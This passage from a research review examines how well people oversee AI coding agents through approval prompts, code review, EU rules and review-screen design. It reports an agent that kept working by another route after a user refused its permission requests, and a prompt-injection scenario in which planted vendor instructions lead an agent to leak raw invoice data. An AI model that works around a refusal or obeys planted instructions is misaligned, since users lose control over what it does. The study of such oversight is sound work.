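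Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for making the automated check the product's default, so it had an interest in a low figure for human approval.

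The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, and the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. It also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell whether testers became worse at recognizing danger or just more willing to approve everything.

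Approving a command also differs from reviewing a patch. A command prompt interrupts someone who is trying to get a task done, whereas a code reviewer has set out to review and can see the proposed lines, which should help. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a bad patch that has passed its tests rarely looks so bad. Because of these differences, the 13.6% figure doesn't predict how many bad patches reviewers catch, but it does show that an approval step can stop fewer than one in seven dangerous actions even when a person is prompted and able to refuse.

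Some evidence from real work also shows that people sometimes approve harmful actions when their own work is at stake. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, and the figure leaves out harmful actions that users refused, so it doesn't measure how often users catch them.

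According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have also either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

### What the prompt leaves out

Users who do read an approval prompt may learn little from it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files, for example by erasing whole drives or leaking passwords. The users' review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the user approved an uninformative prompt (some cases fall into both groups).

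The prompts were uninformative because they showed the command but not its effects. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. Zhong and colleagues also describe an ordinary command to build a project that includes a malicious outside package. The package reads the user's login key during the build, but the prompt doesn't show this, so someone who read the whole prompt would still approve it.

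These reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because few people file a public report when a prompt works. They do show that paying attention does not help reviewers who lack information. A diff gives them more information than a command does, because it shows the change itself, though not all of its effects.

People seem to do much better when the prompts are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending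 money or deleting something.

The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions. Yan's figures imply that it blocked about 40%, while the group that decided on every action blocked about 60%. The group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to its members during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically.

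Even a 40% catch rate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan used at most 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command in a session that could run to more than 50 prompts. The tasks and the people also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. But it suggests that the design of the approval step and the rarity of bad proposals can greatly change the catch rate.

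In Yan's study, the group with standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved more overreach. This also suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make people more careful. People who had already set a rule may have felt they had dealt with the risk. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan does not attribute the result to any single feature.

Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automatic AI reviewer that gave them little insight or control. ChatGPT's chat mode, for instance, required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. They cite earlier research showing that people grant too many permissions when prompts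 overwhelm them.

### How practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from coding agents. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
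|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The first two answers describe a sensible policy of saving attention for risky or surprising requests. The policy works only if the danger is visible in the request. A person following it would stop at a command to delete a folder but approve `python3 setup.py`, even if that script deleted the same folder.

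Some interviewees described how they stopped paying attention. One worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". These accounts point to two causes, habit and lack of time, which would need different remedies. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a real preference, so a tool should not treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

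People probably overstate how careful they are. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. Although these were different people in different situations, a company that surveyed its reviewers instead of testing them could easily overestimate how careful they are.

Refusing an agent's request may not give the user control over what it does next. In one interview, a practitioner described setting OpenAI's Codex agent to ask for permission and then refusing several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued the task, apparently by another route. Salerno and colleagues note that finding another way after a refusal is normal for agents and often useful. But the user could not tell whether the new route stayed within the limits they had tried to set. Someone who refuses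 a patch can have the same difficulty if the agent then proposes a different patch that makes the same mistake in another file.

### Repeat reviewers approve more

Studies of permission prompts cover minutes or hours, but people review patches for months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, among 400 GitHub users. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents between January and July 2025, and together they had written 11,429 reviews. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The difference was larger between the first tenth and the last tenth.

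| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were apparently not becoming more lenient toward everyone.

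Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, because comments became rarer as approvals rose. That inference is weak because reviewers comment largely to point out problems, so better patches would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers were just as attentive. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and so cannot rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified.

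The number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the explanation that all the agents just got better over time. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the data can separate the two effects only roughly.

A follow-up study gives less cause for alarm. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments that the same reviewers left on particular lines. About 73% of the earliest comments contained a question, a block of code or a word that suggests an action, such as "rename", compared with about 71% of the latest, a difference that could easily be chance. References to specific pieces of code did not decline either. So when reviewers did comment, they were about as specific as before. This evidence is inconclusive, because a reviewer who skips a file leaves no comment on it to analyze.

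People also don't always give AI-written code less effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or patches that needed more repair.

A researcher would need to know how many bad patches each reviewer faced and how many they stopped, both early on and later, to tell habituation from justified trust. Anthropic's experiment comes closer to providing this than the GitHub data does, because every tester faced one clearly dangerous command. It is therefore better evidence of declining attention, even though the task was less like code review.

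### Merging without a second reader

Some AI-written pull requests never reach a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of the 33,596 AI-written pull requests in AIDev's sample from popular projects had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, 10.1% had only human ones and 31.1% had both. A person therefore took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

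Many projects review little of their code, whoever writes it, so this alone does not show that human review has collapsed. Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within projects that had both. In those projects, 28.9% of the AI-written ones and 34.5% of the human-written ones had no review. The study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

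In those reviews, about 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A reviewer may give such an instruction after studying the code, or after seeing only that a check failed.

Human review of AI-written code has since become more common, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of the full histories of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the merged AI-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, about 12% had none, close to the steady 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge an AI-written pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026.

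The person who reviews the code is often the one who asked for it. The next table shows who took part in reviewing the merged pull requests, averaged over projects and the whole period. For an AI-written pull request, "author" means the developer who gave the agent the task.

| Who reviewed it | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
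| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether this is more oversight or less depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reader. If the agent is the author, the developer does count, and 65.5% of AI-written pull requests had an independent reader, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is just a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and the figure for AI-written pull requests drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both readings are defensible.

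A developer who asks an agent for a fix knows what they asked for, has the authority to discard the result, and will often know the code well. But they also want the task finished, and if they described the problem wrongly, they may approve a patch that solves the wrong problem, which a second person could notice. The developer's own check may be enough for a routine change, but it is a poor substitute for a second reader on a security fix.

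Projects may already be making this distinction. In projects that sometimes merged without review, 69% of AI-written changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of AI-written bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams choose what to review according to risk. But skipping review of tests is risky if the team then relies on those tests to check the agent's next patch.

All these figures come from public records, which don't reliably show how much reading took place. A developer may study an agent's patch for an hour in their own editor and then merge it without a comment, or record an approval after two seconds.

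Merge rates can't show whether reviewers scrutinized a fix or simply approved it. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The difference could mean that people are more lenient, or that they choose to review the more promising changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9% of the merged agent-written pull requests in its sample were merged exactly as submitted, which could reflect good patches or careless reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 closed pull requests and concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to judge how well an agent performed. A rejection may have more to do with a project's workflow than with a fault in the patch.

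### Green's objection to required approval

An approval step that stops few errors may still do harm by making people feel safe. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions and compared them with research on how people use such systems. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong, and that the policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms. An agency can promise that a person will have the final say and so adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. If the system does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame that person.

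Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the system goes into use. He does not conclude that people should leave such decisions to machines.

The argument partly applies to code. When a vendor says that nothing takes effect without human approval, it accurately describes its product's workflow, but customers may take this as a promise of safety. If reviewers catch 14% of bad patches, their approval adds little safety, yet the reviewer's name is on every merge. But software teams also have protections that a court or a benefits office usually lacks. They can run tests before the decision and restore the old version afterwards. The stakes can also be lower, since a mistake on a help page doesn't send anyone to jail.

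Defenders of the approval step can reply that it has purposes besides catching faults. It may deter careless work, since developers who know a colleague will see a patch have a reason to check it first. It also records who accepted each change, which helps when something breaks, and keeps changes separate so the team can reverse one without losing the others.

These benefits are real, but most don't depend on approval by a person. Version control software records each change and lets a team undo it, even if nobody has read it. Deterrence does depend on someone reading the change, or at least on a credible chance that someone will, and it affects the developer who submits the patch rather than the AI tool that wrote it. It also fades once developers learn that their colleagues approve everything.

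The reply's strongest point is about responsibility. Someone should answer for what goes into the software, and a named approver is an obvious candidate. Holding a reviewer responsible for a fault is reasonable if they had the information, skill, time and authority to stop it, which are the subjects of the first four questions in the test. If the company gave them an hour to review forty patches, the responsibility belongs with whoever set up the approval process.

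Green's remedy is practical for software teams because they can produce the evidence he asks for. A team that wants to rely on human approval can measure how often its reviewers catch bad fixes and how often they reject good ones before it makes any promise about their performance.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

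Together, the two articles cover most of the conditions for real oversight. They don't list time as a separate requirement, though "support" could include it, and they don't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. The emphasis on awareness is also optimistic, since training only partly protected Skitka's students from automation bias.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the package mainly bought time. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the resulting regulation moves the deadline to December 2, 2027 for the eight categories of use listed in the Act's Annex III and leaves the human oversight duties for them unchanged.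 Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

Even then, Article 14 will cover only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. A tool that proposes code fixes is not high-risk merely because it uses AI, so the article will not require most teams with an approval gate for patches to show that the gate works.

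## Review screens that help people catch bad fixes

A team whose reviewers miss bad patches can change what reviewers see before they approve a patch, or what they have to do first. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents often worried that over-reliance on AI makes reviews shallower. Respondents offered useful strategies for the other main difficulties with AI review, such as imprecise comments, but none for over-reliance. Researchers have tested several possible remedies, though mostly on tasks other than code review.

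### Showing what an action will lead to

An approval prompt usually shows only the next step, which can look harmless when the harm depends on earlier ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an AI agent that checks supplier invoices. The user has told it to send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

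Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The consequence summary contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction and then explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Links led to the steps that supported this.

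The summary did not say whether the action broke the user's rules, so the reviewer still had to judge.

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. Each person decided on 12 requests involving email, shared documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload rating (lower is easier) |
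|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the conventional prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points with the summary. The second drop is uncertain, because after adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People were about five seconds faster with the summary than with the log, but still took twice as long as with the conventional prompt.

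Approvals of legitimate requests fell too, so some of the gain could come from people being warier of all requests. Applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled decisions gives a d′ of 1.3 for the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the summary, which means people with the summary were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. They were also less willing to approve requests, as c fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

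Whether that combination is worth having depends on how common bad proposals are. If the same rates applied to patches, and approving a bad patch did nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the summary would do less harm than the conventional prompt as long as more than about 2% of patches were bad. Below that, the extra rejections of good patches would do more harm than stopping the bad ones would prevent, even without counting the reviewers' time. The rates would probably be worse in practice, because people who rarely see a bad proposal have less reason to look for one.

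The summary had no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the summary. Summaries may therefore not help reviewers catch a code fix that changes one function and causes a failure several functions away.

The summaries in the experiment were also correct, which a real tool cannot guarantee. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would supply the summaries, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice a wrong summary.

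### A similar summary for code

Meta's review screen for AI-written code, ARCTIC, compares what the developer wanted with what the coding agent did (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026, *From Code Review to Code Critique*). It infers the developer's intent from their conversation with the agent and from linked documents, without looking at the code. Separately, an AI model reads the diff and describes in plain language what it does. Another model compares this description with the inferred intent and produces a drift score, from 0 for a patch that does what the developer wanted to 100 for one that departs from it completely. The screen also points out the parts of the diff that most need a person's attention.

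Maddila and colleagues credit the drift scores with reducing the mismatch between intent and code by a further 5.76 points during the rollout. The comparison was quasi-experimental, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would give. Also, the people who saw the scores were developers checking changes they had made with an agent, rather than independent reviewers.

A drift score has the advantage of measuring something definite, whether the patch does what the developer wanted. But it would probably have missed the fault in Trae's patch, because an accurate description of the diff would have matched the request, and neither would have mentioned `urlize()`.

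### Making people decide first or wait

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think when they would otherwise rely on a shortcut. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them with 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

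Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, sometimes with a note of its confidence when it was unsure. The others used one of the forcing designs, which made them choose for themselves before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
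|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people follow wrong advice less often, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve, apparently because people did worse with a forcing design when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those meals was about 67%, compared with 72% when people saw the advice at once. This loss of about five points on three-quarters of the meals nearly cancelled a gain of 19 points on the rest. A forcing design could still help at an approval gate if bad patches are common enough and do much more harm than wrongful rejections.

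The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The note about the AI's confidence also made no significant difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much each person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Among the half of participants who scored higher, the forcing designs cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the designs mainly helped people who like to think hard. This may be too strong, because the share fell in both groups, and finding a significant drop in only one does not show that the effects differed.

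The participants who benefited most clearly from the forcing designs also rated them lower than the design that showed the AI's advice at once. On five-point scales, they rated their trust in the AI 3.56 with a forcing design and 3.89 with immediate advice, and their wish to use the system often 3.44 and 3.75. The other half of the participants showed no significant difference in either rating. A team that chooses its review screen by reviewers' preference could easily choose the one that lets more bad patches through.

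The kind of question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people check an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before deciding, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty drafts less often than the "what if" group, though participants found the "what if" question more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from the group that got no question. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the assumptions group the lowest accuracy of the four, so the result is a weak basis for choosing a question.

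Forcing designs can also become less effective over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box, and that adding a forcing design while keeping an impossible deadline may leave less time for the most important cases. Even an honest answer may not reveal what influenced the reviewer. In the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues, people who saw only an AI's recommendation often followed it but never gave agreement with the AI as a reason for their decision.

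The best result from code review itself comes from *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), the experiment with 150 developers that Papotti and colleagues cite. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers had tailored it to the faults in the code under review. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but participants read it once, and a reviewer who sees it above every patch for a year may stop noticing it.

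### When a clearer display adds false confidence

A screen can make errors quicker to find without helping people find more of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the screen of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that searches the web and fills in forms for its user. The existing screen lists every step the agent took, with screenshots. In a first study, 12 people found it wordy and missed small errors. In six attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the agent guessed the youth price, and only three of the six people reviewing those attempts noticed.

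Twelve people then tried three shorter summaries. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognized 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this comparison is rough. People's explanations suggest a reason for the gap. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, although a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

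For the final study, the researchers made a new screen that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of steps. It marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the original screen and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are inferred from the published averages.

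| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly, only because people accepted two more right answers. They recognized the same number of wrong answers as before, but did so faster. They were also more sure of themselves when they accepted a wrong answer, though the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants, and the interval around it only just excludes zero.

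Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks misled participants. The screen showed a check mark beside every requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. One participant said of this display, "It just seems like it's 100% confident".

Hossain's consequence summary avoided this problem by using a separate record of what the agent had done. It made people's confidence in their decisions more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.143 compared with 0.164 for the log and 0.210 for the conventional prompt. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the evidence caused the difference. Still, a patch screen should probably reserve check marks for things a program has tested, and present statements like "this adds no new vulnerabilities" as the model's claims.

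### What happened to review time at Meta

Working reviewers sometimes check AI patches even without a specially designed review screen. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe another Meta tool, which takes a reviewer's comment on a colleague's code and generates a patch to address it. The colleague can then apply the patch. In a randomized trial in October and November 2024, Meta compared reviews that included these patches, generated by GPT-4o, to reviews that had none.

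When reviewers could see the AI patches, code changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers also spent 6.7% longer looking at the changes, according to the results table, although the text gives 5.5% for this too. Feedback from engineers suggested that reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's patch before they accepted the change.

Meta withdrew this version and ran a second trial in which reviewers saw the patch only if they opened it. Authors still saw it in full. The increases shrank to 0.4% and 1.2%, and neither was statistically significant. In the first trial, authors applied the AI's patch for 10.71% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.53% in the second.

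Meta called these "safety trials", but the safety measures were all lengths of time. By those measures, the time reviewers spent checking an AI's patch counted as a problem. For a team that relies on reviewers to stop bad patches, an extra 6.7% of their attention could be worthwhile. The trials did not measure how many bad patches reviewers caught when they could see the patches, or how many more got through once they couldn't. Authors applied patches at a steady rate, but that doesn't show whether more bad patches got through, because authors could have applied the same number and chosen worse ones.

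A good argument for Meta's decision is that authors usually know their own code best and experienced reviewers are already overloaded. But the decision leaves one person checking the AI's patch instead of the previous two.

### A patch screen that uses these findings

Suppose a tool proposes Trae's patch to Django, which changed `escape()` and left `urlize()` alone. A review screen could take the reviewer through these steps:

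1. The screen shows the original problem report in full, with the diff beside it, and asks the reviewer to look for security faults.
2. It describes the effects on other code: "This patch changes the text that `escape()` returns. `urlize()` reads that text and stays the same. No test runs the two together." Each sentence links to the relevant lines.
3. The reviewer can run the tests on the old and new code with one click, and can try an input of their own.
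4. The reviewer chooses "approve", "reject" or "unsure".
5. Only then does the score appear: "90%. This is the tool's estimate that the patch fixes the reported problem and breaks nothing else. Of the last 200 patches in this project with a score near 90%, 164 were good." The reviewer can now change their answer.

The wording in the last step makes clear that the score rates the patch. Without it, a reviewer could mistake a score for whether the fault is real for a score for the fix. The screen should also show whether the score already reflects the test results, so that the reviewer doesn't count them twice.

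In this example, the past record shows that patches scored near 90% were good only 82% of the time. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* offers some support for giving that record as a count. In the study, 50 people judged whether pictures of skin showed cancer. They answered first, then saw an AI's answer with no confidence score, with one of two kinds of percentage, or with a frequency. People switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher only if they saw the frequency. But the frequency did not protect them from wrong advice. Among people who had first disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI, 12 of 21 switched to it with the frequency, compared with 8 of 18 with no score, a difference that could easily be chance. The wording was also more complicated than a simple record. It gave how many of 100 similar pictures the AI would call benign, then how many of those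 really would be benign.

A count also shows how little evidence there is. If only 12 of the earlier patches were security fixes and nine of them were good, the observed rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%. The record may also have to leave out rejected patches, because their outcomes are usually unknown. If reviewers have been rejecting some of the bad patches, leaving those out will make the tool look better than it is.

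The second and third steps give the reviewer the best chance of catching Trae's mistake. The project's own tests would pass again, which could be falsely reassuring. But the description of effects would direct the reviewer to `urlize()`, and trying a web address that contains special characters could reveal the fault. This depends on the tool detecting that `urlize()` uses the output of `escape()`. Software can often trace direct connections like this one, but it will miss some longer ones, and a reviewer who trusts the list of effects may not look for effects it omits.

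When the screen withholds the score until the fifth step, after the reviewer has made a first choice, a high score cannot discourage them from reading the patch. The score also cannot save them any reading, so the design suits security fixes better than spelling corrections. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A reviewer in a hurry could still click "unsure" every time to see the score. Deciding first also does not guarantee independence. In the skin cancer experiment, everyone answered first, but they still switched to the AI's wrong answer in 46 of the 86 cases where they had disagreed with it.

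A team that records each reviewer's answer before and after they see the score can later compare both answers with how the patch turned out. It can then count how often the score changed a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse.

Only one of these elements has direct support from an experiment on how well people find faults in code review.

| Element of the screen | Tested on code review? | Closest evidence |
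|---|---|---|
| Request to look for security faults | Yes | Braz and colleagues, 150 people reviewing code |
| Effects of the patch, linked to evidence | Only in part | Hossain and colleagues, 80 people on office tasks; Meta's drift scores, shown to developers checking their own changes |
| Tests the reviewer can rerun | No, inferred | Research on programmers who check AI suggestions as they write code |
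| First judgment before the score | No, inferred | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people choosing ingredients |
| Past record as a frequency | No, inferred | *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, 50 people judging skin pictures |
| Statement of what the score is about | No, inferred | No experiment, only the risk of mistaking one claim for another |

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) examined how seeing a program's results while editing it affects programmers' over-reliance and under-reliance on AI-generated code. Its participants were solving programming tasks, not approving patches to existing projects.

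*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment on the second element. Developers would review agents' changes with the diff alone, or with the diff plus the original prompt, a short summary of the reasons or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers intend to measure the defects people find, their false alarms, whether they accept the right changes and how long they take. None of the four versions includes a confidence score, so the effect of showing one late would need a separate test.

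## Using scores to decide which fixes a person sees

A tool can also keep its score hidden and use it to decide which patches a person reads, who reads them and which take effect unread. A hidden score can't lead a reviewer to skim. But an inaccurate score can do more damage when used this way than when shown to a reviewer, because a bad patch may take effect without anyone reading it.

### Ways to route patches

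Tool B, the calibrated tool in the earlier example, scores 800 patches at 98%, of which 16 are bad, and 200 at 58%, of which 84 are bad. A team could do any of the following:

- Withhold the 200 low-scored patches and have a reviewer read the rest.
- Send the 200 to a specialist and the rest to an ordinary reviewer.
- Apply the 800 high-scored patches automatically and have a reviewer read the 200.
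- Have a separate automated check approve routine changes and refer the others to a person.

The table compares the options that use Tool B's score. We assume that the reviewer rejects 60% of bad patches and 10% of good ones, and that the specialist rejects 90% of bad patches and 5% of good ones. We count each accepted bad patch as 9 units of harm and each rejected good one as 1.

| Routing | Patches people read | Bad patches merged | Good patches lost | Total cost |
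|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 1,000 | 40 | 90 | 450 |
| Withhold low scores | 800 | 6 | 194 | 252 |
| Low scores to a specialist | 1,000 | 15 | 84 | 217 |
| Apply high scores automatically | 200 | 50 | 12 | 458 |

Applying high-scored patches automatically has about the same total cost as reading everything, but requires only a fifth of the reading. Withholding low-scored patches lets the fewest bad patches through, but discards 116 good ones before anyone sees them. It also leaves the reviewer with little to contribute, since merging the remaining 800 patches unread would raise the total cost only from 252 to 260.

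The ranking depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a bad patch does 99 times as much harm as losing a good one, withholding becomes the least harmful option by a wide margin.

The number of fixes a person needs to review also depends on how well the score separates good patches from bad ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and the other for 29.6%, presumably because the second system's uncertainty estimates predicted its errors better.

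### What Google's filters withheld

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters on an AI repair tool at Google. The first, abstention, runs before the tool attempts a repair. An AI model reads only the bug report and estimates the probability that a repair would succeed, and the tool skips the bug if that probability is below 50%.

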